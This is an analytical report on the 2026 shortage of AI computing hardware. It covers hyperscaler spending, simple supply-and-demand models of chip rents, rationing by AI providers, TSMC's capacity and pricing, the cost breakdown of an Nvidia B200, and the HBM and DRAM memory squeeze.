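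The hyperscalers' capital spending was larger and grew more steadily. The table gives Vanguard's totals. The 2026 total must be an estimate, since the year is not over.

| Year | Hyperscaler capital spending | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |

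The companies' own guidance for 2026 is a little lower. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the October figures for Amazon ($220 billion), Google ($195–205 billion), Microsoft ($170 billion) and Meta ($135–145 billion) to get $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Totals differ between sources partly because some include Oracle, and because companies account differently for equipment acquired on finance leases. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion in October but blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Its chief financial officer said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card for the AI*).

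These sums overstate the growth in computing capacity. About 35% of Google's technical investment in the third quarter went into data centers rather than servers and networking. Higher prices for memory and other components also raise spending without adding capacity.

Spending rose about as forecast, but companies had underestimated how much AI would be used. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected from the existing trend that five hyperscalers would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter. They spent $156.1 billion, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026). *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in the spring several leading AI developers worried that they had bought too little compute. A few months earlier, the common fear had been that the industry was building too much.

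### Why cheaper AI did not reduce the need for chips

Better software and smaller models let each chip produce more tokens, but they can increase total demand for chips if lower prices lead customers to use many more tokens. The effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If an improvement halves both the chip time and the price per token, customers use 2^e times as many tokens, where e is the elasticity, and total chip use changes by a factor of 2^e / 2. Chip use rises by 41% at an elasticity of 1.5, stays the same at 1, and falls by 29% at 0.5. Economists call a rise in total use after an efficiency improvement the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865.

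Total chip use has gone up, and CNAS concludes that growing demand has overwhelmed the efficiency gains. Epoch AI's growth rates suggest the size of those gains. If tokens grew tenfold while computing capacity grew 3.4-fold, and chips were about as busy as before, the computing used per token fell by about two-thirds in a year. This is close to the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms, though they measured something different.

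This does not prove that the elasticity is above 1, because models also learned to do new things, such as writing and testing whole programs, which would have raised use even at constant prices. Epoch AI points out that efficiency makes large models good enough for new jobs but also lets small models take over old ones. Separating the effect of price from that of new abilities would require a price cut with no change in quality. If customers then spent less in total on tokens, the elasticity would be below 1 and efficiency would be saving chips. Idle chips at unchanged rents, while token traffic kept growing, would also suggest this. Neither had happened by the spring of 2026, when rents were rising and providers were sold out.

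### Why a shortage moves prices so much

Let P be the rent for a chip-hour and Q the number of chip-hours rented. A simple model of the market has one equation for supply and one for demand:

supply: Q = A × P^s

demand: Q = B × P^(−d)

Here s and d are the elasticities of supply and demand, and A and B are the amounts that owners would offer and customers would want at a rent of one dollar. The market balances where the two quantities are equal, so P^(s + d) = B / A. Taking logarithms and looking at changes gives

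Δln P = (Δln B − Δln A) / (s + d)

If only demand shifts, the log of the price changes by the shift in log demand divided by the sum of the elasticities of supply and demand. The price therefore changes a lot when both elasticities are small. The table assumes that demand rises by 50% (ln 1.5 = 0.405) and that the elasticity of demand is 0.5. All the elasticities are illustrative, not measured.

| Elasticity of supply | Change in price | Change in quantity |
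|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +97% | +7% |
| 0.5 | +50% | +22% |
| 2 | +18% | +38% |

The first row resembles the market over a few months. Owners cannot rent out many more hours when their chips are already in use, and a new factory takes two to four years to build, so the market adjusts almost entirely through price. The last row is closer to what happens when manufacturers have time to expand.

Demand for computing responds more to price over several years than in the short run. A company that has sold subscriptions or is halfway through a training run will pay much more for chips before it cuts back, but cheap computing eventually leads people to build products that did not exist before. A short-run demand elasticity of 0.5 is therefore compatible with the Jevons paradox, which requires a long-run elasticity above 1.

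The same equation shows why rents can turn around quickly. Suppose capacity grows 3.4-fold in a year, with the elasticities in the first row. If demand grows fourfold, the price rises by 31%. If demand only triples, the price falls by 19%. Prices can therefore fall even when demand is growing quickly, if owners have planned for more.

Long contracts make the swings in rent larger. If 80% of chips are committed for years, a new customer can bid only for the other 20%. Extra demand equal to 10% of all chips then raises demand for the available chips by 50%, enough to double their rent in the example. This may help explain why the rent of a Blackwell chip rose 48% in about two months, from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in April 2026 on the Ornn index cited by Hindustan Times, while many older contracts stayed at their old prices.

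### Rationing

Several AI companies responded to the shortage partly by limiting what a subscription buys. Most AI companies' customers pay a fixed monthly fee, so an extra request costs them nothing. The large providers have mostly kept basic subscription prices unchanged. A company that raised them while competing for users would risk losing customers.

In late March 2026 Anthropic tightened its usage limits between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, and for a while it doubled the allowance during quieter hours. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, the coding tool Windsurf introduced daily and weekly quotas in March, and GitHub put new limits on its Copilot assistant in April. OpenAI switched its pricing for businesses using its coding agent, Codex, from a flat price per message to billing by the token. This makes businesses pay according to how much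 they use, which in effect raises the price for the heaviest users.

Some of the rationing took the form of unplanned outages. Anthropic's API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, so it was down for almost 23 hours. At the 99.99% that software companies typically promise, it would have been down for 13 minutes. The head of the software company Retool told the Wall Street Journal that he preferred Anthropic's model but had moved his company's agent to OpenAI because of the outages.

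OpenAI also closed the app and website of its video generator, Sora, in April 2026, partly to free chips for coding and business tools. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up projects because it lacked compute, and that she spent much of her time looking for any still available at short notice.

Cloud companies rationed computing power through contract terms as well as prices. Toward the end of 2025 CoreWeave, the largest neocloud to do so publicly, raised its prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years, up from one. A startup that needs chips for six months and cannot commit to three years is shut out, however much it would pay per hour. Rental indexes do not record these minimum commitments, or the usage caps and outages.

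### Double orders and speculative demand

Buyers who fear a shortage have a reason to order more than they need. CNAS describes how this happened in the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022. Carmakers and electronics companies canceled orders early in the pandemic because they expected a slump, and chipmakers gave the capacity to other customers. When sales recovered, the carmakers could not get it back. They could not finish cars because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars, and the industry lost an estimated $210 billion in revenue in 2021. Customers then placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting enough. Manufacturers expanded to meet this inflated demand and ended up with excess capacity and heavy losses.

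That experience contributed to the current shortage. TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as demand for AI chips began to rise rapidly. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that each chipmaker assumes OpenAI will buy all of its chips, according to 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026) ("Altman: chipmakers are overestimating OpenAI's demand"). When there was essentially one supplier, it could ask companies like OpenAI what they needed and plan accordingly. With several suppliers, the same demand is counted more than once. If three chipmakers each plan to supply 60% of what a customer needs, they will together build 80% too much, even though the customer has not ordered anything twice. Duprey's *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning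 to Investors Betting on Endless AI* (2026) says he made the remarks at an event on 16 November. Altman is well placed to know, though he also bargains with these suppliers over prices. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports that he still thought supply was behind demand in the short term.

Double orders and double counting can't explain the shortage of early 2026, because they inflate only order books and forecasts. The chips that were sold out in March had already been delivered, and providers were turning away customers who wanted to use them. AI companies weren't simply giving that use away, either. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. On revenue of $16.8 billion, this implies a compute bill of about $9.9 billion.

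Companies can also hoard rented chips, taking more than they need for fear of finding none later. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* say that some AI startups had committed to more servers than they needed and were quietly trying to pass them on, one of several signs of weaker demand in late 2026. Precautionary renting may therefore explain some of the spring's rent increase, but there are no figures for how much.

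The case that demand is speculative is much stronger for chips that have not yet been delivered. Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease, nearly all for computing, come to $900.9 billion, or about eleven years of revenue at its October rate. According to The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*, OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030. That is about fifteen times its annualized revenue. These plans make sense only if revenue keeps growing very fast. Some of the money also comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips. Fakti.bg cites estimates that AI companies backed by Nvidia could provide about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue next year.

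The hyperscalers can use money from their other businesses to pay for chips, but they too have less cash to spare. The four companies in Fitzgerald's count had $62 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, in the year to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier. Signed commitments are probably harder to cancel than the duplicate orders of 2021. But if revenue falls short, the buyers will have more chips than they can use, and they can rent out the extra ones for whatever price they can get.

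## Why can leading-edge chip production not grow faster?

AI chip production cannot rise much within a year, because every step depends on a few companies and a new chip factory takes three to five years to reach full output. TSMC, which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, also invested cautiously after ChatGPT appeared, so it had little new capacity ready when demand jumped in 2026. It has raised its prices far less than the shortage would allow, and most of what a buyer pays for an AI chip goes to its designer.

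### Machines and clean rooms

Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto a silicon wafer one layer at a time, a process called lithography. Making leading-edge chips requires machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines.

Accounts differ on whether the supply of EUV machines holds production back. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that new factories raise AI computing capacity only 1.2-fold a year, and that a limited supply of the machines will keep growth that low until at least 2030. He gives no source for this. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, that he foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion plans because it arranges equipment with its suppliers well in advance. Both could be right if ASML can supply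 the expansion TSMC has planned but not a much faster one. An analyst on the call mentioned that ASML had just announced an increase in EUV capacity for 2028.

Chipmaking machines stand in clean rooms, where a speck of dust can ruin a chip. Clean-room space was the immediate limit in early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). TSMC had to finish more buildings before it could install more equipment. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

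TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but it has made an exception for 3 nm. It plans to start volume production at a new factory in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027, at one in Arizona in the second half, and at one in Japan in 2028. In October 2026 it added another Tainan factory to the plan, due in the first half of 2028, according to udn's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on TSMC's investor conference. Until these factories open, TSMC can make more 3 nm wafers only by converting 5 nm equipment, moving some production steps to other factories, and raising the output of its existing lines.

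### How the 3 nm lines filled up

According to CNAS, TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at only about 70% of capacity in early 2025 but have run near or above 100% since late that year. Utilization can exceed 100% because capacity is a planning figure, which TSMC can exceed by, for example, postponing maintenance. Chiam and colleagues, whom CNAS cites, expected utilization to pass 100% only in the second half of 2026.

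Much of the growth in TSMC's 3 nm output in 2025 came from filling idle lines, and by 2026 none were left. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components estimates wafer shipments by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by an assumed wafer price. By this method, TSMC's shipments of 3 nm wafers rose 64%, from 244,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to 400,000 in the fourth. Going from 70% to 100% utilization raises output by 43% without new capacity, so capacity grew by only about 15% (1.64 / 1.43 = 1.15), or about 25% with SemiAnalysis's wafer counts.

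The main AI chips were all moving to 3 nm at about the same time, including Nvidia's Rubin (the generation after Blackwell), Google's newest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, with most of the rest going to phones and ordinary processors.

AI companies expanded quickly by outbidding makers of other products for wafers. Dwarkesh breaks the recent threefold yearly growth in AI computing capacity into 1.4-fold from better chips, 1.2-fold from new factories, and 1.8-fold from wafers that used to go to other devices. The last source of growth can't continue for long, because raising AI's share of wafers from 60% to 86% multiplies its supply by only 1.43, and taking the rest would add another 16%.

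Weak phone sales could free some capacity. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers intended for phones in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, if Nvidia could also get the memory and packaging for them.

The 2 nm node does little to ease the shortage for now. CNAS reports that customers have booked its capacity through 2028, although TSMC expects to more than double that capacity in 2027. The node provided 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3% in the second.

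### When TSMC expects to catch up

TSMC has not said when supply will meet demand. CNAS reports that Wei said in April 2026 that this would not happen until 2027, but the transcript does not support that claim. When an analyst asked him for a date, Wei mentioned 2027 without finishing the thought, then said that factories take time to build and that he expected supply to stay very tight.

In July, Wei called the gap "very big". One analyst suggested that demand for 3 nm and newer wafers was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply and asked whether the true figure was much larger, but Wei declined to give a number. He expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, perhaps with a dip along the way. In October, TSMC's management still considered AI demand far greater than supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026).

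The opening dates of the new factories are more informative than these statements. A factory that starts volume production in 2027 may not reach full output until 2028 or 2029. Before then, supply would probably match demand only if demand weakened or customers found another foundry.

### A bottleneck that moved

Packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited the output of AI chips during the shortage of 2023, while wafers were plentiful. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) reports that TSMC's 5 nm family of nodes, used to make the H100, was running at less than 70% of capacity because sales of phones, PCs and ordinary servers were weak. Nvidia ordered wafers early, and TSMC stored them almost finished until there was room to package them. Packaging capacity and HBM already went mostly to AI chips, so AI companies could not use capacity left idle by weak demand elsewhere,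 as they could with wafers.

TSMC has since expanded CoWoS, its advanced packaging, about sevenfold. Epoch AI's compilation of analysts' estimates gives these monthly capacities, with growth calculated from the midpoints:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | +159% |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | +87% |
| 2026 (projected) | 90,000–110,000 | +43% |

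Packaging lines are easier to add because they need less capital than wafer factories. TSMC plans to spend 70% to 80% of its 2026 capital budget on advanced process nodes, and 10% to 20% on packaging, testing and mask making combined.

According to CNAS, the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025 was electricity for data centers. A company can't use chips it has no power to run, so it orders fewer. Chipmakers then see less demand than they otherwise would and build less capacity, so a power shortage can contribute to a later chip shortage. But power cannot have been an extreme constraint for the whole market. H100 rents include the electricity to run the chip, and they fell through most of those two years, though partly because newer chips arrived.

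By early 2026, chips were again the main constraint, especially 3 nm wafers and memory. Wei said in January that his customers had told him to worry about silicon first, not the other bottlenecks. Companies felt the change at different times. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives said a few months later that they were short of chips rather than power.

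Packaging became a problem again in 2026. In March, Chiam and colleagues described it as tight but easing, partly because TSMC had little reason to build packaging lines for wafers it could not make. In July, Wei said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and that he welcomed Intel's competing technology because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. He also mentioned a shortage of the machines that test finished chips. Wafer, memory and packaging lines are now all nearly full, so expanding one adds few chips unless the others expand too.

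### Why TSMC did not build more

TSMC spent $101 billion on factories and equipment from 2023 to 2025. It spent $40.9 billion of that in 2025, according to Longport (2026), so it averaged about $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024. Its annual spending did not exceed the 2022 level until 2025. Because factories take so long to build, TSMC's lower investment in 2023 and 2024 reduces supply in 2026 and 2027.

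Holding back on expansion looked sensible at the time. SemiAnalysis reported that TSMC's shipments fell from nearly 4 million wafers a quarter to 3.2 million in early 2023, as the pandemic boom ended. AI was then too small a part of TSMC's business to make up for the lost phone and PC orders.

The cost of an idle factory explains much of the caution. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at the 5 nm node and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at 2 nm. The owner has to recover this sum from the wafers that the factory actually sells:

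capital cost per wafer = (cost of factory / years of use) / (yearly capacity × utilization)

If a 2 nm factory costs $29 billion and TSMC writes it off evenly over five years, the capital cost is $5.8 billion a year. With a capacity of 600,000 wafers a year, that is about $9,700 per wafer if the factory is full, $13,800 if it is 70% full, and $19,300 if it is half full. A 3 nm wafer sells for about $20,000. The estimate is too low in that it leaves out interest, materials and wages, but too high in that buildings and some equipment last longer than five years.

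Wei therefore discounts his customers' forecasts. He said in July that he believes each forecast, but "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." Added together, the forecasts may include the same future users more than once. TSMC also sends teams to American data centers to check that there will be buildings and electricity for the chips it delivers.

TSMC's relationships with other customers limit how much capacity it gives AI companies. CNAS reports that TSMC reserves capacity for buyers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even at lower prices, as insurance against a collapse in AI demand. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which helps design Google's chips. Wei denies playing favorites. Chiam and colleagues, however, see AI customers getting clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. TSMC may be protecting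 Apple's existing share while giving most new capacity to AI companies.

TSMC may also be cautious because it bears the loss if it builds too much, while its customers bear most of the loss if it builds too little. If it had strong competitors, building too little could also drive customers away. Samsung has won some of Tesla's chip orders, and Intel has the support of the US government, but Wei says that moving to another foundry and reaching volume production takes about five years. He has an interest in discouraging customers from switching, but TSMC's own long lead times make his estimate plausible.

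TSMC is now investing much more. In July it raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and in October it kept the new range, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Some of the increase covers higher equipment prices rather than extra capacity. In July TSMC also announced a further $100 billion for Arizona, but gave no firm schedule.

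### Are leading-edge chips more expensive to make?

A chip's price can rise because manufacturing costs more, or because the foundry or the chip's designer adds a larger margin. A wafer's price covers the manufacturing cost and the foundry's margin. Epoch AI's central estimates are $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer, $18,500 for 4 nm and $20,000 for 3 nm, so a 3 nm wafer costs about 14% more than a 5 nm one. These estimates are rough, with a range of $17,000 to $22,000 for 3 nm.

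A more expensive wafer can still make computing cheaper if it holds more working transistors:

cost per transistor = wafer cost / (chips per wafer × yield × transistors per chip)

If yield (the share of chips that work) stays the same, cost per transistor falls only when transistor density rises by a larger percentage than the cost of a wafer. TSMC expects A14, the node that follows 2 nm in 2028, to fit close to 20% more transistors into a given area. A14 would therefore reduce the cost of a transistor only if the cost of making a wafer rose by less than about 20%.

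Bajarin argues that the long decline in cost per transistor has reversed. His model uses estimates of wafer prices, yields and transistor density for a large AI chip made in one piece. It puts the cost of a billion transistors at about $5.40 at 5 nm and about $11 at A16, an advanced version of the 2 nm node. He says the decline continued through the second version of 3 nm, although costs had been nearly flat for years. Costs are now rising partly because the newest nodes use a different transistor design, so chipmakers can reuse much less of their old equipment.

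An increase is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Bajarin gives a range from the high single digits to the low teens for A16 and puts more weight on the trend than on the level. His model is proprietary, and his firm sells the full report to investors. Comparing a new node with one that has been in production for years can also exaggerate the increase, because yields improve with experience and chipmakers eventually recover the cost of their equipment. Chips assembled from several smaller pieces would waste less silicon than the large chip in his model.

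In any case, a reversal at 2 nm can't explain the price of Nvidia's current chips, because Blackwell uses a 4 nm node and Rubin uses a 3 nm node.

### Who gets the money for a B200

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* lets us compare the causes. The B200 contains two logic dies of about 800 square millimeters each. About 64 dies of this size fit on a wafer, and at a 60% yield about 38 of them work. At $17,000 per wafer, each working die costs about $450, so the two cost about $900.

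The rest of the $6,400 is $2,900 for memory, $1,100 for packaging, about $1,000 for losses during packaging, and roughly $500 for other parts. The losses are large because a failed package ruins the logic and memory inside it. Epoch AI assumes between 65% and 95% of packages work.

The table breaks down a B200 price of $35,000, the midpoint of the reported range of $30,000 to $40,000. It splits packaging losses between logic and memory in proportion to their cost, and assumes that TSMC keeps 60% of what Nvidia pays it, about TSMC's overall gross margin in 2025.

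| Part of the price | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's cost of making and packaging the chip | $900 | 3% |
| TSMC's gross margin | $1,340 | 4% |
| Memory, including its makers' margins | $3,660 | 10% |
| Other parts | $500 | 1% |
| Nvidia's gross margin | $28,600 | 82% |

Nvidia's share of the price is 79% at $30,000 and 84% at $40,000. These figures overstate its profit because they leave out research, software and other company costs. Nvidia also sells most Blackwell chips inside servers and racks, whose other components probably carry lower margins. Its company-wide gross margin has been about 73%.

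The same breakdown can be used to estimate roughly how much the other two causes could add. The B200 has 208 billion transistors. If each billion transistors cost $11 instead of $5.40, as in Bajarin's model, the chip would cost about $1,160 more to make, which is 3% of its price.

Foundry price increases matter even less. TSMC's gross margin rose from 62.3% in late 2025 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. If production costs had stayed the same, prices would have risen about 17% (a wafer's price is its cost divided by one minus the margin). An increase of that size on the $2,240 that TSMC receives for a B200 would be about $375, or 1% of the chip's price. The true increase was probably smaller, because TSMC attributes most of the margin increase to lower costs, fuller factories and a favorable exchange rate.

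TSMC could charge far more for its wafers. After packaging losses, a $17,000 wafer yields about 15 B200s, which together sell for more than $500,000. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says he does not want to force customers out of the market with sudden price increases. Because TSMC rations wafers instead of auctioning them, much of the extra profit from the shortage goes to Nvidia and other companies further along the supply chain.

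Scarcity explains only part of Nvidia's margin. Its gross margin on the H100 was already above 85%, according to SemiAnalysis, which credited the company's pricing power and the lack of equally good alternatives. The B200's gross margin seems to be no higher. Nvidia's margin explains why AI chips sell for so much more than they cost to make, but not why the B200 costs more to make than the H100 did. Memory accounts for a large part of that difference, because a B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM and an H100 has 80.

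The next generation may bring a larger price increase. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* puts the price of a Rubin GPU at about $55,000, 57% more than a B300. By Epoch AI's estimates, a 3 nm wafer costs only about 8% more than a 4 nm one. Because logic makes up such a small part of a chip's price, more expensive wafers could account for only a few hundred dollars of the roughly $20,000 increase.

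## Why did memory become so scarce?

Memory became scarce because AI added large new demand just after the three main producers had cut investment. The producers also moved a growing share of their wafers to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which yields much less memory per wafer than ordinary DRAM. The average price of DRAM rose about four and a half times in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and buyers of phones and PCs are paying much of the added cost.

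### Why AI chips need so much memory

A language model generates text one token at a time. In the simplest design, the chip reads all the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) from HBM for every token, and does only about two operations with each parameter. Reading the parameters usually takes much longer than the arithmetic.

A model with 30 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 60 gigabytes (GB). An H100 holds 80 GB and can read about 3,350 GB a second, so reading all the parameters once takes 18 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.06 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed, so the logic is idle more than 99% of the time.

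Providers reduce this waste by serving many requests together, since one reading of the parameters then produces a token for each. The time for one step is roughly that of the slower task:

time per step = max( (W + b × K) / M, b × C / F )

W is the size of the model, b is the number of requests, and K is the memory that stores each request's earlier calculations. M is the speed of the memory, C is the number of operations per token, and F is the number of operations the chip can do per second. W + b × K also has to fit in the chip's memory. If K is 1 GB, the H100 has room for 20 requests, and a step takes 24 milliseconds, with arithmetic taking up about 5% of that time.

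A B200 has 192 GB of memory and reads about 8,000 GB a second. It has room for 132 requests and, like the H100, needs 24 milliseconds per step. It therefore writes 6.6 times as many tokens as the H100, although its peak arithmetic speed is only 2.3 times as high. Faster logic alone would not have increased output in this example. Training depends less on memory speed, because the chip processes many tokens each time it reads the parameters.

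The amount of memory a model needs grows with the length of its input, which is one reason agents need so much hardware. Larger models and longer inputs also raise demand for ordinary DRAM and storage in servers, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026).

Chip designers have responded by adding HBM, though not in every generation. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, 50% more than the B200. Rubin stays at 288 GB, and Rubin Ultra is due to carry 384 GB in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：DRAM供不應求！供應商握HBM定價主導權 估明年合約價倍數上漲* (2026), which reports research by the Taiwanese firm TrendForce. Nvidia is reportedly considering stacks of eight memory dies instead of twelve for Rubin Ultra. That would cut the memory per chip by a third but let the same number of dies supply 50% more chips.

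### What HBM takes from ordinary DRAM

HBM and ordinary DRAM come from the same factories. CNAS reports that a gigabyte of HBM needs three to four times as many wafers, partly because its dies are larger and more of them fail. If a producer moves 10% of its wafers to HBM, it loses 10% of its DRAM output and gets back only 2.5% to 3.3% as HBM. In general, if HBM takes a share h of the wafers and needs k times as many per gigabyte, total output is

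output = 1 − h + h / k

where 1 is the output with no HBM at all.

TrendForce's estimates imply a somewhat smaller loss. They show HBM using 18% of DRAM wafers in 2025, 22% in 2026 and about 30% in 2027, but making up only 8%, 9% and 13% of the memory produced. These shares imply that HBM needs about 2.5 to 2.9 times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM (k). With k at 2.85, HBM reduces total output by about 14% in 2026 and 20% in 2027. Producers would have to start about 11% more wafers in 2027 than in 2026 to keep the supply of ordinary DRAM level.

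AI servers also need ordinary DRAM, so HBM is only part of the explanation. In March 2026, the research firm Gartner's *Forecast* (Pant, 2026) projected that servers of all kinds would take 38% of DRAM by capacity that year, about four times HBM's share.

At first, HBM was more profitable than ordinary DRAM. In mid-2025, the current type of HBM cost more than four times as much per unit of capacity as DDR5, the newest standard for ordinary DRAM, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). But producers negotiate HBM prices once a year, so those prices lagged when ordinary DRAM prices soared. By early 2026, a wafer of DDR5 server memory earned more than a wafer of HBM.

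*TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) gives an average HBM price of $1.67 per gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte) for 2026. The research firm Counterpoint put the third-quarter average for all DRAM at $1.90 per gigabit, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026). HBM was selling for less than ordinary memory even though it needs about three times as many wafers per gigabit.

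Producers now have a strong argument for raising HBM prices, since they could earn more by moving wafers back to DDR5. TrendForce expects HBM to average $3.70 per gigabit in 2027. It expects HBM4, the type used in Rubin, to rise from $2.05 to between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit, according to IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行* (2026). At those prices, the 288 GB in one Rubin GPU would cost $6,900 to $12,700, up from about $4,700.

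### Busts, losses and slower progress

Memory producers that expand during a shortage tend to finish their factories at about the same time, and the resulting glut can ruin the weaker ones. CNAS reports that such busts cut the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three: Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The three earned 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026).

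The last bust came in 2023. Micron's average DRAM price fell by nearly half in its 2023 fiscal year, according to Libnanews' *AMR Price* (2026). The resulting losses led memory producers to cut investment that year and the next.

In earlier decades, memory makers could have raised output by fitting more memory on each wafer, but CNAS says these gains in density have stalled over the past decade. A DRAM cell stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, which is hard to shrink further without losing the charge. Output from the same number of wafers doubles in about four years if density grows 20% a year, but takes about fourteen years to double if density grows 5% a year.

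DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint, while the amount of memory shipped rose only about 4%. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high. SK hynix (2026) reported an operating profit of 80% of revenue for the quarter, and Samsung's chip division reported 72%. Much of this is scarcity rent, and the memory makers, unlike TSMC, have kept a large part of it.

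### Prices since 2022

Producers sell most memory at contract prices, which they negotiate with large buyers every month or quarter. On the much smaller spot market, traders and distributors buy and sell leftover stock, so spot prices move daily and react strongly to sentiment.

The table gives average contract prices from DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price service, for two common chips. One is an 8-gigabit chip of DDR4, the older DRAM standard, and the other is a 128-gigabit chip of NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. The 2021 prices come from 정's *D램, 11월 고정거래가격 '보합'…낸드플래시도 전월과 동일*. The October 2025 prices come from ZDNet Korea's *D램 7개월·낸드 10개월 연속 상승…메모리 가격 회복세 지속* (2025), and the April 2025 and August 2026 prices come from 세계일보's *8월 D램·낸드 가격 역대 최고치 경신… 상승률은 둔화* (2026). All other prices come from HeadTopics' *AI 수요에도 D램 상승세 둔화, 낸드 23개월 만에 하락 전환* (2026).

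| Month | DRAM (DDR4, 8 gigabits) | NAND (128 gigabits) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | $3.71 | $4.81 |
| January 2025 | – | $2.20 |
| April 2025 | $1.70 | – |
| October 2025 | $7.00 | $4.35 |
| August 2026 | $25.00 | $30.50 |
| November 2026 | $28.00 | $28.20 |

The DRAM chip cost about seven and a half times as much in November 2026 as five years earlier. This exaggerates the rise for memory in general, because the chip is DDR4, which the large producers are moving away from. Micron's average DRAM price fell in 2023, then rose by a little over 10% in fiscal 2024, by just over 40% in 2025 and by about 180% in the year to early September 2026. That left it at roughly 2.2 to 2.5 times its 2022 level. This average understates late 2026 prices because it covers a whole year.

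The steepest increase came in the first quarter of 2026, when TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise 90% to 95% in three months (*Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded*, 2026). It forecast a rise of 10% to 15% for the fourth quarter.

A fairly small shortage was enough to cause this. In its March outlook, Gartner expected a 6.3% shortfall in supply to raise DRAM prices by 125% in 2026. In the model used earlier for chip rents, this implies that the elasticities of supply and demand add up to only about 0.08. Both are low because a phone can't work without memory and producers can't add much of it within a year.

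Spot prices fell only temporarily in the spring. Kundu (2026), in *DDR5 prices drop nearly 30%*, reported that the spot price of a common DDR5 chip had fallen to $37.20, while TrendForce still expected contract prices to rise about 60% that quarter. By late November the spot price was $60.83, according to GSMinfo's *Ціни на пам’ять DDR4 нарешті почали знижуватися після рекордного подорожчання* (2026).

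Spot prices for DDR4 fell about 7% during November. In past downturns, contract prices followed spot prices down after a few months, but this time spot prices have further to fall before the two meet. On 5 November, a 16-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $81.68 on the spot market, 57% above its September contract price, according to 이 (2026), in *DDR5 현물가격 '1% 하락', 또 'AI 고점론'…삼성·SK하이닉스 수요 위축되나*.

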